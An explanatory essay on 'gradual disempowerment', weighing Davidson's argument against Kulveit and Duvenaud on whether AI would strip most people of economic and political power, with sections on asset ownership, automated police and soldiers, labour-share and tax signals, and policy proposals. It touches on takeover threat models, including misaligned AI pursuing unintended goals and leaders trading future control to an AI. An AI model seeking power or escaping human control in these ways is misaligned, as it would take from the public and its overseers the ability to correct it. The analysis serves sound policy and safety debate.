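Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks Kulveit and colleagues overstate how many people would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he agrees that most people could lose their influence once states no longer needed their work. But he thinks owners, executives and officials would keep theirs unless the AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its operators had not intended.

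His economic argument considers who would receive the income that workers lost:

- If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of assets, who are human.
- If AI systems do earn wages, people can keep making more chips and running more copies. Competition then pushes those wages down to the cost of running the systems, which leaves them nothing to save.
- If AI systems still earn more than they cost to run, a government can tax the surplus at over 50% and give the money to people.

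Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. He thinks a few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies. With honest AI advisers, they should notice if they were about to lose power through competition, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

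Kulveit replied in the comments on the post that holding power on paper is different from using it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects government AI systems to serve the institution rather than the people who nominally run it, so those people would approve decisions they had not really made. If the systems instead obeyed one person, such as a president, the country would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight this.

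Another commenter pointed out that British kings were forced to give up their power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. On this reading, rulers give up power when somebody can take it from them, which resembles an AI takeover more than a slow drift. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that leaders may simply accept bad bargains. Someone might agree to let an AI do as it liked after a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

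Davidson's argument seems stronger for the first few decades, because the people in charge would have excellent advice and strong reasons to follow it. But even if he is right, ordinary people would have little protection. A small group with nearly all the power could stop paying everyone else as easily as a machine economy could, unless conscience restrained the group. His view also suggests a different remedy, spreading ownership and control among many more people before a few people secure them.

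### Living on assets

Davidson suggests that the government spread ownership by taxing AI and giving everyone some of the money. The law would require people to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Each person would then have their own income, so the government would not need to redistribute again or vote for a new payment every year.

Each account would need $400,000 to provide an income of $20,000 a year at a 5% return. Giving that to 340 million people would take $136 trillion, about three quarters of what all American households owned in late 2025. If the economy and household wealth both grew tenfold, the same sum would be about 7.5% of household wealth. That wealth is very unequally distributed today, with the poorer half of American households owning about 2.5% of it.

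How much people gain from owning shares also depends on when they can buy them. Someone who replied to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. If the biggest gains come before ordinary people can buy shares, they may own only companies that have already become expensive. A public fund could avoid this by buying shares early.

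Duvenaud doubts that the rest of society would keep respecting the property of people who contributed nothing. He compares them to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Owners of a machine economy might be like a powerless monarch, nominally in charge of a system they did not understand. He calls this one of the vaguer parts of his argument and accepts that people might keep a small income from their property forever.

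The aristocracy is a more encouraging example than he suggests. Many landowners profited from industrialisation because they owned coal or the land on which towns grew. Landowners were still among the richest people in Britain in the 1870s. Their position then weakened, partly because cheap imported grain lowered their rents and elected governments taxed their estates. Most lost their influence long before they lost their property, and the courts continued to protect their title to it.

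However, governments have taken private savings from ordinary people. In 2008 Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts. Hungary's did much the same from 2010, and told people who wanted to keep their accounts that they would stop earning a state pension. Both governments had won elections and still needed their people's work. They promised public pensions in exchange, but savers lost the right to control their own money.

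Davidson answers such doubts by arguing that property already depends entirely on the state, so moving from wages to investment income would not make people more dependent on it. The person answering for Kulveit objected that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good objection because each theft could do far more damage than before, even if the risk of theft is no greater.

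Wide ownership could still make a seizure politically difficult, because a government that took every account would anger nearly every voter. It could more easily take only the accounts of an unpopular minority, or let inflation and taxes gradually reduce the accounts' value. Drago and Laine also want a law that bars AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. This would stop AI systems from legally outbidding people on their own behalf, but human owners could still use AI to outbid others.

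### Police and soldiers who cannot refuse

Elections and property both depend on people who carry weapons. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and more than 700,000 police officers. A president who lost an election and wanted to stay would need many of them to cooperate, and any of them could refuse.

Soldiers' hesitation helped end martial law in South Korea. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and commanders failed to carry out orders to drag members from the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited citizens' resistance and soldiers' reluctance.

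An automated force with no such reluctance could have cleared the building before the vote. Amodei mainly fears that autonomous weapons will leave too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's help. In his later essay he warns that such an army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. He also says American law may not prevent a government from recording conversations in public places and using AI to work out the loyalties of most citizens. A secret ballot would not protect people whose opinions the government already knew.

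Duvenaud thinks governments might feel forced to use this power. If 30% or 40% of people had no job, they would have plenty of time to block roads and occupy buildings, and AI could help them plan it. He expects the state would restrict protest to avoid collapse. Wiblin noted a tension, since people who could bring down the state would not be powerless. Duvenaud answered that the state would crack down on them because they had that power.

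This prediction depends heavily on who carries out the crackdown. Human police would have to confront their own relatives and neighbours, and a government that expected them to refuse might prefer to raise the basic income. A government with automated police might choose repression instead.

Machines could also protect elections if their designers made them obey the law. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, and suggests that branches of government outside the executive might help supervise them. For example, a president might need separate approval from a judge and the legislature before deploying many of them at home, and be unable to override a refusal by either. He adds that AI companies need watching too, and suggests they promise not to build or stockpile military equipment privately.

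These controls have to be in place before the automated forces are. A legislature can insist on them while the government still needs soldiers who might refuse an order. Once a president has a loyal automated force, the legislature may be unable to impose anything on him. The people who fuel, repair and supply parts for the drones could still provide some protection for a while, but they would be a much smaller group than the soldiers, and AI might eventually do their jobs too.

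### Signs in the public accounts

A fall in the labour share, the proportion of output paid to workers, would be an early sign that people's work was losing its importance. In the third quarter of 2025, American workers received 53.8% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest figure since official records began in 1947. But the share had already fallen from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, well before modern AI. Economists have blamed that decline on trade, the growth of very large companies and earlier kinds of automation, so AI isn't necessarily responsible for the latest figure.

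The next sign would be a fall in how much governments could raise from taxes on work. Irwin, Wu and Barez reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes could raise as a share of national output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when the tax rises. If ε is 1, a government could raise at most 37.5% of output with this tax when capital receives 40% of income, about 9% when it receives 90%, and about 1% when it receives 99%. American governments at all levels now spend more than a third of national output, so they would need another source of money long before wages disappeared.

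In the year to September 2025, individual income tax provided about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. Not all of this money comes from work, because individual income tax also covers profits from selling shares. If AI made shareholders richer while wages fell, revenue from individuals could stay high even as the government came to depend on a small number of owners. A better measure of how much the government depends on work would separate tax on earnings from tax on investments.

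Drago and Laine's warning sign is a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from company tax. In the United States, that share fell from about 11% of federal revenue in 2024 to about 9% in 2025, despite enormous spending on AI. This was partly because a new law let companies deduct more of their investment immediately. A falling share is therefore not necessarily reassuring, because it can mean that governments have chosen not to tax AI profits.

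Ireland shows that a high share can be misleading too. Company tax provides more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten company groups pay over half of that. Ireland remains a secure democracy, and it has set up a public fund to save part of the money. Its government still needs Irish workers, taxpayers and officials. A more useful warning would be several changes happening together, such as a falling labour share, less revenue from earnings and growing use of automated police or soldiers.

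### What governments and companies have proposed

Politicians and AI companies have suggested several ways to share the income from AI, but few have become law. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend, according to The New Republic. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each trillion dollars would give everyone about $118 a year. Paying everyone $20,000 a year would require a $170 trillion fund, so at first the dividend would be a small supplement to wages.

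Depending on who voted the shares, owning half of them could also give the government control of the companies. This control might help the public supervise AI, but it would give a president who wanted to escape elections both the revenue and the machines. The fund would be safer if independent trustees voted the shares and the law gave each person an enforceable right to the dividend.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed something similar in 2021. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. A fund would distribute the cash and shares to every adult, and each would own their shares individually. The land tax would partly address the problem of owners who move abroad.

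Amodei recommends starting with measures to keep people in work, such as tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. He accepts that these measures would make the economy less efficient, but thinks the gains from AI would probably make up for the loss. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would support long-term payments such as a universal basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people assets as well as income.

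An American law already provides something like a very small capital account. Since July 2026 the government has been putting $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Congress did not design the program for an economy without work, but a later government could expand it to give people more shares that they own individually.

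A token tax would tax the use of AI instead of its ownership. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing a percentage of the price, so a 10% tax would add ten cents to a $1 service. Cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens customers had used and report the tax due. If they could not verify the number, they would apply a rate based on typical use, and if that failed, they would inspect the system itself.

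A token tax would apply only to final customers, so businesses that used AI to make other products would pay nothing. This would avoid taxing the same work repeatedly, but it would also exclude much AI use. To pay everyone $20,000, a 10% tax would have to cover $68 trillion of sales, over twice the size of today's American economy. Customers could also avoid the tax by running models on their own computers, a problem that Irwin, Wu and Barez list for further research. The tax therefore looks more useful as one source of revenue among several, particularly for countries that use AI but host no AI companies.

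Other measures are meant to give workers a say while employers still need them. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti describes how Japan ties some automation subsidies to keeping or retraining staff. Norwegian unions have accepted new technology in return for guarantees about wages, training or new jobs. In the United States, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But only 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Ramamurti notes that membership is especially low in the industries most exposed to AI.
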